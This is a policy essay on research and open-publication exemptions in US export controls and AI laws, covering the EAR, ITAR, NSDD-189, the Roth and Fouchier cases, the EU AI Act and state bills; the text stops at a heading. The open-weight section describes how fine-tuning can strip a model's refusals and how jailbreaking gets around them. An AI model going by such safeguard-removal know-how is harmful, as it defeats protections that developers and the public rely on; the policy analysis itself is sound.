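# Research and open-weight exemptions in AI law: lessons from export control exclusions

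## What export controls restrict and what they leave out

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send to other countries. They cover physical goods, which officials can hold at a port, but Cremean (2026) also lists services, technology, information and money. Information is difficult to control because a government that restricts a dangerous technology has to decide how to treat those who publish it. They include scientists who publish their results, programmers who post their code and, more recently, companies that release AI models for anyone to download.

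US export law has long excluded openly published information and ordinary university research, and some AI laws now contain similar exemptions. Whether such exemptions suit AI is disputed. When Trump administration officials raised the possibility of export controls on Chinese open AI models, the industry campaigned against them. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed that banning such models would be a terrible idea, but argued that this was no reason to exempt them from the risk-reduction duties that apply to other AI models. A government that chooses not to ban publication must therefore still decide what duties, if any, publishers have.

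### Licenses and the agencies that issue them

An export license is a government permit to send a controlled item to a recipient abroad. Two sets of rules matter most here. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives advanced AI chips, specialized radios and fracking equipment as examples. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other military items, and the "technical data" needed to design, make or operate them.

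The EAR rest on a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. As GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) sets out, the act lets Commerce keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and investigate both civil and criminal violations. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

An item can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without needing a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the rules that defines their reach, sets out the order of steps. An exporter first determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR." That category starts with everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, minus a list of exclusions. If an exclusion applies, the exporter has no obligations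 under the EAR. If none applies, the exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99. The exporter then determines whether sending this item to this country and this recipient for this use requires a license.

The ITAR are much stricter. Bloomfield and colleagues (two of the three are former State Department lawyers) say that almost any transfer of controlled technical data to a foreigner requires authorization, with a few narrow exemptions.

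### Exports that never cross a border

An export can take place without anything physical moving. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, lists emails, conversations, video sessions and cloud downloads alongside FedEx parcels as ways to export. An engineer in Ohio who emails a controlled design to a supplier in Germany has exported it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, however, sending or storing an unclassified file abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo.

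The engineer can also export the design without leaving Ohio, because the law treats showing it to a foreign colleague at the next desk as an export to the colleague's country. This is usually called a "deemed export". Under the EAR, it happens when someone releases controlled technology or source code (a program in the form people write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States. A conversation or a look at the equipment can count as a release. Releasing object code, the same program translated into machine instructions, does not count. The ITAR have a parallel rule for technical data (*22 C.F.R. § 120.50*). The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Deemed Exports*).

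The two regimes also treat nationality differently. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, while under the ITAR every citizenship the person holds or has ever held counts. If a researcher who was an Iranian citizen is now a Canadian citizen, a release to that researcher in Boston is an export to Canada under the EAR, and to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR.

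Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* states that most university research involves no deemed export, and the EAR exclude what a teacher releases in a catalog course or its teaching laboratory. The University of Pittsburgh still warns its staff that a foreign student's part in teaching or research on a controlled item can raise a deemed export problem, even when all the work happens on campus. The risk arises in narrower cases, such as when a professor shows a foreign doctoral student a sponsor's confidential manufacturing process.

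Where the rule applies, it can slow work that nobody meant to stop. Bloomfield and colleagues describe AI companies that test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. Many of the best testers are Canadian, British or European. Sharing a controlled test result with one of them, even in an office in San Francisco, may require a license that takes a month or more, while the companies try to finish testing in weeks. OpenAI made the same complaint to the White House in October 2025. OpenAI has an interest in loosening rules that apply to it, but the mismatch in timing is apparent from the regulations themselves.

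The exclusion for published information does not cover these testers' results, because the results are confidential. Telling one Canadian colleague a secret can be an export, even though posting the same information on an open website generally is not, since publication takes it outside the EAR. One reason for this rule is that a government gains little by licensing what anyone can read, but that reason applies less well to a file that a person can run.

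### Model weights and hosted models

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these weights, which number in the billions or more, until the model produces useful output. The final weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining them, determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of both and enough computing power can run the model.

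Developers release models in roughly two ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send in questions and get answers back. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the license forbids certain uses or the developer keeps the training data secret.

Unlike the user of a hosted model, someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so the developer never sees the requests and has no account to suspend. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. This shifts the weights toward new behavior at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, but they choose what to allow and can inspect the examples.

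Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A model's refusal to help with a weapon depends on its weights, and further training can alter those weights until the model stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, lists this danger alongside jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The report also stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Users can jailbreak hosted models too, but the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and fix a weakness for every user at once. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to download it, and the old copies keep working.

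A company that hosts a model can cut off all access to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If it had published the weights a month earlier, it could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

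The order also departed from BIS's earlier position. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Making software available for download abroad did count as an export. Hosting a model was therefore the safe course, since posting its weights was an export unless the exclusion for published information applied. A BIS rule of November 2026 has since narrowed this position for computing power. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

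### Three ways to spare an activity

Lawmakers can protect research or publication from a control in three ways. People often call all three "exemptions", which hides how much they differ.

The most complete form of relief is exclusion from scope. The law does not apply, so there is ordinarily no license to seek, no notice to file and no record to keep. For example, the Export Administration Regulations do not cover an unclassified paper that a physicist posts on an open website. The closest AI example is a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers whose weights were open to everyone did not need a license under this control, however powerful the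 model. The control was never tested in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal removed the list entry for model weights.

A license exception gives exporters less freedom than an exclusion, because the item stays under the law and can be sent without a license only while certain conditions hold. License Exception GOV, for example, lets an exporter share controlled technology with a foreign ministry that is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefense, for official, noncommercial use. In AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,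 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but lifts the requirement for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. BIS does not call this a license exception, but it works like one because the permission ends if the exporter stops filing the reports.

The third way is to keep the activity under the law but impose fewer requirements on it. Under the EAR, an exporter can send certain biological technology without a license to the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The technology is still subject to the EAR, so a recipient may need a license to pass it on to someone from another country. The main example for AI is the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. It sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use, and separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform many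 tasks and go into many products. The Act leaves some scientific research outside its scope. It also exempts suppliers of certain models under free and open-source licenses from part of the required documentation, but their other duties still apply.

In all three cases, the party seeking relief has the initial job of showing that it applies. The physicist has to judge that the paper really is public, the chip exporter has to file the reports, and the model supplier has to be ready to show that its license meets the European definition. Under BIS's scope rules, foreign products with only a small share of controlled US content (10 or 25 percent, depending on the destination) fall outside the EAR, but the exporter must calculate that share and keep a record of the method. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS, the only agency with the power to decide whether the EAR apply. The scope rules do not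 cover who must prove what in court if BIS later disagrees.

Four questions show how any of these exemptions works, in export law or AI law. The first is what act or actor qualifies, such as posting a file, doing research or being a university. The second is who decides, the person claiming the exemption or an official, and whether the decision comes before or after the release. The third is what remains controlled despite the exemption. BIS, for instance, excludes published software in general but still controls files ready for a machine to make a firearm frame, even when they are already on the internet. The fourth is what happens when the claim is false. An exporter who wrongly skipped a license for chips can stop the next shipment. A developer who wrongly treated a set of weights as exempt may be investigated and penalized, but other people will already have copies.

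## How export law defined fundamental research

The research exclusion goes back to an argument in the early 1980s about Soviet access to American universities. Scientific exchange programs had multiplied during détente in the 1970s, and officials in two successive administrations suspected them of giving the Soviets militarily useful knowledge. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) quotes Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, who compared the KGB's network abroad to a gigantic vacuum cleaner for formulas, patents and blueprints.

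Export controls at the time suited hardware and secret documents, but officials began to extend them to conversations between scientists. They told university researchers in microelectronics that export rules covered the results of their Defense Department contracts. They also abruptly refused visits by particular foreign scientists. In 1982, Defense officials warned speakers at an optics symposium in San Diego that their unclassified talks might break export rules or the terms of their contracts. Many speakers got the warning only days before the symposium, and speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 planned papers.

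### The Corson report

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had meanwhile sponsored a study of the problem. It is usually called the Corson report, after the panel's chair, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. According to the National Academies, the panel held three two-day meetings in Washington with the departments of Defense, State and Commerce and with the intelligence agencies. The Rand Corporation prepared a separate analysis of technology losses, and a group at Cornell collected the views of research universities. Six panel members with the highest clearances also saw more highly classified material. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) records that this smaller group met intelligence officials twice, in May and June 1982.

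The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American military technology, but very little of it from universities. Intelligence officials estimated that Soviet and East European spy services had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology, and that most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications. In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, Inman (1982) told a Senate subcommittee that only a small percentage came through exchanges between scientists and students. Inman was then deputy director of the CIA, so this assessment came from outside the universities.

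When the panel asked for examples of damage from academic sources, the agencies had none, but they did describe misconduct by visitors. Some visitors had strayed outside their agreed field of study or evaded travel restrictions, and one or two had done something plainly illegal. The agencies also complained of visitors who spent too long in the library, though Deutch and colleagues remarked that most American researchers would look suspicious on their own campuses by that standard.

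This evidence is weaker than its later influence might suggest. The National Academies acknowledged that the government had only started collecting such data systematically in late 1981. To prove a loss, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory into a Soviet weapon, and do so often enough to generalize. The intelligence agencies had also given priority to larger leaks, so nobody had examined leaks from universities very closely. The panel called its negative finding "open to varying interpretations." The finding is good support for the claim that universities leaked little compared with spies and diverted shipments, but weaker support for the claim that they leaked nothing important.

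The panel also distinguished the theory and news of progress that scientists share in papers and talks from practical know-how, which a visitor mostly learns by working in a laboratory for months. The agencies worried most about visitors gaining know-how this way.

In its recommendations, the National Academies opposed any restriction on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met four conditions at once:

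- It was developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

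Some research that met all four criteria might still not justify secrecy. For this small "gray area," the panel proposed written agreements. A contract could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part directly and give the funding agency 60 days to request, but not order, changes to a manuscript. The panel also advised against using the EAR or ITAR for gray areas in government-funded university research.

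### The 1985 directive

President Reagan's administration simplified this scheme three years later in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely with other scientists. It distinguishes this work from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, where companies or governments ordinarily restrict the results.

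The directive's policy is that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." When national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government controls it through classification, which formally marks information as secret. The funding agency must decide before the award whether to classify the work, and must periodically review its grants afterwards. This eliminates Corson's gray area between unrestricted research and classified research, which is done under rules that most universities refuse to accept.

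However, the directive's ban on restricting unclassified fundamental research has an exception that people tend to forget. The ban applies "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," and export controls rest on statutes. The National Academies' *Overview of DOD-Sponsored Fundamental Research* attributes to NSDD-189 the statement that classification is "the only appropriate mechanism" of control, but those words do not appear in the directive. A commenter made the same argument to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it was revising its export rules. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) rejected the argument as incorrect, because BIS can control unclassified technology that falls outside the research exclusion. University researchers therefore depend more on the wording of the regulations than on the directive.

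Later administrations kept the policy. Seven weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice wrote to Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, that NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect" while the administration reviewed its export rules (Rice 2001, *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*). Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, reaffirmed the directive in a 2010 memorandum.

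Carter's memorandum also gave contracting officers a shortcut based on the Defense Department's budget codes, in which 6.1 means basic research and 6.2 means applied research. Work funded under 6.1 counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it, while work funded under 6.2 counts if a university does it on campus. The memorandum makes an exception for rare cases where applied research is likely to reveal the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods critical to defense, and where the contract records the restrictions. Budget codes describe what the money is for, so this is partly a definition by purpose. Under the EAR, however, a 6.1 project can still lose the exclusion if its researchers accept limits on publication.

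### The EAR text, clause by clause

The exclusion is in section 734.8 of the EAR, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) reproduces along with the neighboring rule on published information. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly in the field. The researchers on the project must also not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons."

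BIS adopted this version in 2016 and dropped the 1985 references to basic and applied research and to industrial development, reasoning that the core idea was publication without restriction and that the extra words changed no outcomes. Thirteen commenters generally favored a shorter definition, and seven wanted to keep the old one. BIS also made a more practical change by adding software to the exclusion. The draft had covered only "technology," and 32 commenters objected, some pointing out that scientists may write their findings in a computer language. BIS declined to add physical products.

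Technology or software falls outside the Export Administration Regulations if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research" and the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion therefore applies before publication, and it does not mean that the information is harmless. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of questions and answers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued with the rule of the same name, includes the case of a professor who wants to tell a visiting Chinese ceramics expert about unpublished results. BIS answers that the professor probably needs no license but should assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about "anything of potential military value." BIS gives a similar answer about an Iranian correspondent.

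**Prepublication review.** Research counts as intended for publication if the researchers are free to publish it. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reviews a manuscript to protect patent rights, provided this delays publication only temporarily, or to check that it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor gave the researchers. The exclusion is lost if the sponsor can use the review to keep the new results as trade secrets, even if doing so would require the researchers' consent. BIS applies this to a corporate laser scientist who wants to compare results with a Vietnamese colleague. The scientist may need a license while the company can still withhold the results, but not once the company has cleared them all for publication and the scientist intends to publish.

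Government reviews follow a different rule. For example, a contract may give the Defense Department 90 days to review papers and require its approval for each foreigner who joins a project. These requirements are specific controls, but a general reminder in the contract that export laws exist is not. Researchers who comply with the controls keep the exclusion for whatever they are then free to publish. If they share results in breach of the contract, the release is subject to the EAR, and they may face criminal penalties as well as a contract dispute.

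Research results become subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. The change is not retroactive and affects only the part withheld. It applies even when researchers withhold results out of caution. If virologists remove a dangerous method from a paper for security reasons, BIS treats that method as subject to the EAR and the rest of the work as excluded. A careful researcher therefore takes on export obligations that a less careful colleague who publishes everything does not have. BIS can defend this because a license can still protect information that stays secret.

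The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, but not controlled technology or software that someone releases to researchers for use in their work. A company might want to give a confidential design to a university group with a Chinese member. If the agreement lets the university publish the design freely, the EAR do not apply, but if the parties have agreed to keep it confidential, the company must work out whether it needs a license before sharing it. Physical inputs and outputs also stay under the rules. In another of BIS's examples, American and British universities can discuss their joint research on the Marburg virus without a license, but need one to send virus samples to Britain.

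BIS's example of a doctoral thesis on a controlled technology shows how the exclusions for fundamental research and published information work together. The university holds the thesis but does not keep it readily available in its library, so it is not "published." The author can still send a copy to a colleague abroad if the research behind it was fundamental. Otherwise, the author has to check the control list and may need a license, even though the same thesis would not be subject to the EAR if it were readily available in the library.

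Under these clauses, whether research counts as fundamental does not depend on how useful it is to a foreign army, and depends little on where it takes place. BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, but evidence of restrictions rebuts the presumption. Research at a company can qualify on the same terms.

### The stricter ITAR version

The ITAR exclusion, in 22 C.F.R. § 120.34, uses much of the language of NSDD-189 but is narrower in two respects. First, it covers fundamental research only "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S.," so corporate laboratories and American professors working at foreign universities cannot use it. Second, it disqualifies university research if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and specific controls on access and dissemination apply. It has no equivalent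 of the EAR list of permitted reviews, and no clause that restores the exclusion to researchers who comply with their contract.

A university may have projects under both regimes and must work out which one applies to a project before it can judge a contract clause. In 2015, eleven commenters told BIS that the different standards for prepublication review would make compliance difficult, and asked both agencies to adopt the EAR standard. Twenty-two asked for six months to prepare for the new rules, most of them because of this mismatch. The State Department then held back its own revision of the research definition, which left the older text in place and avoided a worse conflict.

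### United States v. Roth

The best-known prosecution of an academic under these rules shows that a university setting gives researchers little protection. John Reece Roth was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. The university was a subcontractor to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company with an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a drone's wings. Roth employed two foreign graduate students on the work, Xin Dai from China and Sirous Nourgostar from Iran. The project was subject to export restrictions, but Roth let the students access technical data, and in 2006 he took project documents to China despite a warning from the university's export control officer.

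A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defense articles and services without a license. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that data from this stage of the project were not defense articles. He also argued that he had not acted willfully, because the government had not shown that he knew the items were on the US Munitions List, which sets out what the ITAR control. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions. It held that the government had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the list.

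The court did not decide the appeal on the definition of fundamental research, so Roth is weak authority on the definition's limits. It better shows how people lose the exclusion in practice. A professor working with graduate students in a field where he had published for years could easily think of the project as ordinary academic work, but the terms of the contract meant that it was not. A sincere belief that university research is exempt would have helped him only if the jury had accepted that he held it.

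### The Fouchier case and the European test

European law words its exemption differently, and a Dutch dispute over bird flu research shows the effect. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told his team that, under the EU regulation on items with both civilian and military uses, they needed an export license to send their manuscript to the American journal *Science*. Erasmus applied under protest, the government granted the license in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper that June.

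Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had never needed the license. The EU regulation exempts "basic scientific research," which it defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective." In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It found that the team had a practical aim, which was to make the virus transmissible through the air. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received the license it applied for. The appeal court did not decide whether the experiment was basic scientific research.

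Fouchier believed the work answered a scientific question, whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The district court decided that the same experiment had an engineering goal. Both descriptions are reasonable, which is a problem for a test of purpose. Much applied science can be described either way, so the outcome depends on how broadly a judge states the aim.

The paper would have been an easy case under section 734.8 because the researchers meant to publish it, and the EAR doesn't require a license to submit a paper to a foreign journal. But in December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the researchers and the journal to leave out the experimental details. It reversed this advice a few months later. If American researchers had agreed to such a request, the omitted details would have become subject to the EAR.

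A definition based on openness is practical because an official can check a contract for publication limits far more easily than a scientist's motives, and the researcher can know before starting whether the work qualifies. It also lets the researcher keep almost any unclassified project outside the EAR by refusing restrictions and publishing the results. A definition based on purpose lets the government stop at least some dangerous papers before they appear, but it exposes harmless applied work to licensing and exempts secret work motivated by curiosity. The American rule, based on openness, cannot distinguish a dangerous open result from a trivial one. NSDD-189 left that to classification, which an agency can readily impose on work it funds but much less easily on other work.

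### Funding rules that narrow the exclusion

The research-security measures of 2025 and 2026 mostly work through federal funding and leave the wording of section 734.8 unchanged. This shift dates back at least to January 2021, when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, told agencies to protect federally funded research from foreign exploitation. The guidance that followed required institutions with at least $50 million a year in federal research spending to set up security programs. Agencies also increasingly use "controlled unclassified information," a label for material that is not secret but needs protection. The National Academies warn that this category has blurred the boundary of fundamental research. The Defense Department now uses contract terms to exclude projects containing such information from treatment as fundamental research. In practice, this brings back something close to Corson's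 gray area, but with broader categories than his panel had in mind.

*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes several newer steps. The National Science Foundation has restricted awards to people and institutions associated with certain foreign talent recruitment programs. The Education Department opened a new portal for reporting foreign gifts and contracts. In September 2025 members of Congress introduced the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, which would deny universities federal funds for fundamental research done with listed foreign entities or with any Chinese university that does defense-related research. Congress considered and dropped a more intrusive proposal to make universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for designated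 foreign entities.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has gone furthest. A memorandum of January 8, 2026 barred it from funding entities on its list of Chinese military companies and increased annual security reviews, according to the American Institute of Physics report *DOD increases restrictions on fundamental research with foreign entities*. The department also keeps the 1286 List, which names foreign institutions it considers a threat to the research it funds. But under its guidance for reviewing fundamental research proposals, joint papers and patents alone are not enough to deny funding.

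The effects became visible in October 2026, after the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding (Peck 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). A press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar* (2026), reports that more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern" were terminated. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants every research agency to follow the Pentagon's example. His SIRA Act would bar federal research funds from supporting collaborations with entities the government has determined to be a risk. Universities have asked Congress to take account of the security measures they already take, and the Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026)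 warns against duplicative or counterproductive requirements.

The audits count terminated collaborations but do not show how many had leaked anything, so they do not overturn Corson's finding about universities. They do, however, reduce the protection that the exclusion offers. A professor can discuss unpublished fundamental research with a colleague from a listed Chinese institute without an export license, but the university can still lose its grant over the partnership. The test has shifted from whether the work is open to whether the partner is on a government list.

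Funding terms can also directly affect whether research keeps the exclusion. Under the EAR, researchers must comply with any specific national security controls in their funding to keep it, and these controls include limits on foreigners' participation and on sharing drafts with them. It is less clear whether a bar on partnering with a listed institution is such a control. A professor who ignores a specific national security control in an award risks violating export law as well as losing the grant.

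## Research exemptions in AI laws

Researchers keep the US export control exclusion by staying free to publish. Of the EU AI Act's two main research exemptions, one depends instead on what an AI system is for, and the other on whether anyone has begun to use or supply it. In the United States, New York exempts academic research at its own universities, but California's law on the most powerful models has no research exemption.

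### The two EU exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, "including their output," that are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ..." Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but the Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption.

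The 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed neither research exemption. They entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and their most important effect was to postpone duties for high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as medicine, hiring and policing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows new wording in the data protection paragraph between the two exemptions but none in the exemptions.

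Both exemptions rely on terms the Act defines. A developer places a system or general-purpose model on the market by first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A developer puts a system into service by supplying it for its first use, including the developer's own use in the EU.

The scientific-use exemption covers an AI system only if it was built solely for research and is used solely for research. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that builds a system to analyze cancer images and uses it only for laboratory studies. The exemption doesn't apply if a university buys a company's lung cancer tool and uses it only for research, because the company did not build the tool solely for that purpose. They could not determine whether the exemption covers a melanoma detector that a hospital team starts building for patients but decides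 halfway through to finish as a research tool.

A company can qualify too. Meszaros and colleagues treat an organization's public or private status as only an indication, and base the decision on whether the activity is exclusively scientific. But the Act does not define "scientific research." Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented research," which is exempt only until the product reaches the market or goes into service. Under the recital, any other system used for research stays subject to the Act. Recitals are part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them.

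Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks for the missing definition in the EU's chemicals regulation, which also separates scientific from product-oriented research. The regulation defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research, while finding ways to get more work out of the chips that train a company's models would be product-oriented.

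The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Without a limit on scale, an exemption can depend only on purpose, and the dispute over Ron Fouchier's bird flu experiment showed how easily the same work can be described as science or engineering.

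The development-phase exemption is easier to use because it covers commercial work. A company can build a medical product it intends to sell and have no obligations under the Act until it supplies the product or starts using it. Testing outside the laboratory is the main difficulty, since the Act requires a testing plan, consent from participants and approval from the authorities. Meszaros and colleagues consider a device that records conversations between doctors and patients in a hospital room and sends them to the developer's laboratory, where a diagnostic system makes predictions that no doctor sees. They think this could still count as real-world testing, because the system is doing the job it was built for. If the device only checked whether the data connection worked, it would probably still be in development.

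### How publication can end an EU exemption

Computer scientists usually post code and models alongside their papers, and the major conferences encourage it. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face may place it on the market, since the definition includes free supply. The model would then lose the development-phase exemption. They argue that the scientific-use exemption would not cover it either, because that exemption mentions only putting a system into service. Meszaros and colleagues read the scientific-use exemption more broadly, as also covering systems placed on the market solely for research.

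Wernick and Meding discuss several good objections to their reading. Freedom of science is a fundamental right in the EU, and supply counts only if it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's guide to product rules excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding reply that nonprofits can act commercially under the same guide, and that the Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies. Under the guide, officials should also consider how regularly someone supplies a product. The objection about commercial activity is therefore fairly strong for a doctoral student who uploads one model and much weaker for a corporate laboratory that releases a new one every few months.

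If Wernick and Meding are right, the Act has nearly the opposite effect to the EAR, because a researcher who posts everything is safest under the American export rules but most exposed under the European AI rules. Breaches of the Act's high-risk requirements can bring fines of up to 15 million euros. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to release models without the surrounding software, state that the release is only for scientific research and make downloaders agree to this. They also want the EU to confirm a freedom to publish, either by amending the Act or through an official interpretation, but the 2026 amendments did not do so.

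The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 109 would exempt anyone who either develops or uses a general-purpose model for scientific research, whereas Article 2(6) requires both development and use for that purpose. Pistillo points out that under EU case law a recital cannot override an article, so a scientist who adapts a commercial model should not rely on Recital 109 alone.

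### State laws and bills in Congress

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing for research. *Section 1426* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains these exemptions, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

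The RAISE Act's research exemption depends first on the kind of institution and then on what it is doing. A university in New York could train a powerful model for academic research without duties under the Act, but the words "to the extent" suggest that it would lose this protection for a commercial service built on the same model. A company running the same experiments would not qualify, even if it published every result. The wording does not mention universities in other states or the corporate partner in a joint project.

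The exemption may matter little in practice for now. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and few universities could pay for that. An earlier version also covered "distilled" models, smaller ones trained to imitate a powerful model, which universities could much more easily afford. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped distilled models from the final version.

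California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold but has no academic exemption. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as any "person" who trains a model above that threshold or starts to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the lack of a broad university exemption as a difference between the two states. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some large universities exceed that, so one that trained such a model might face the same duties as a company.

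SB 53 makes some allowance for testing. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model, but giving outsiders access to the model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This would cover a university group testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. The allowance depends on the purpose of the access, and the developer's other duties still apply.

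In Congress, the main proposals also set their coverage by scale. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments," so heavy research spending would bring a company under the law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing for any developer whose systems cross a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Calling a project research would not affect whether either bill applied to it, and most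 universities would fall outside both because they spend too little and use too little computing power.

None of these tests depends on whether researchers share their results.

### Colonna's argument about regulatory arbitrage

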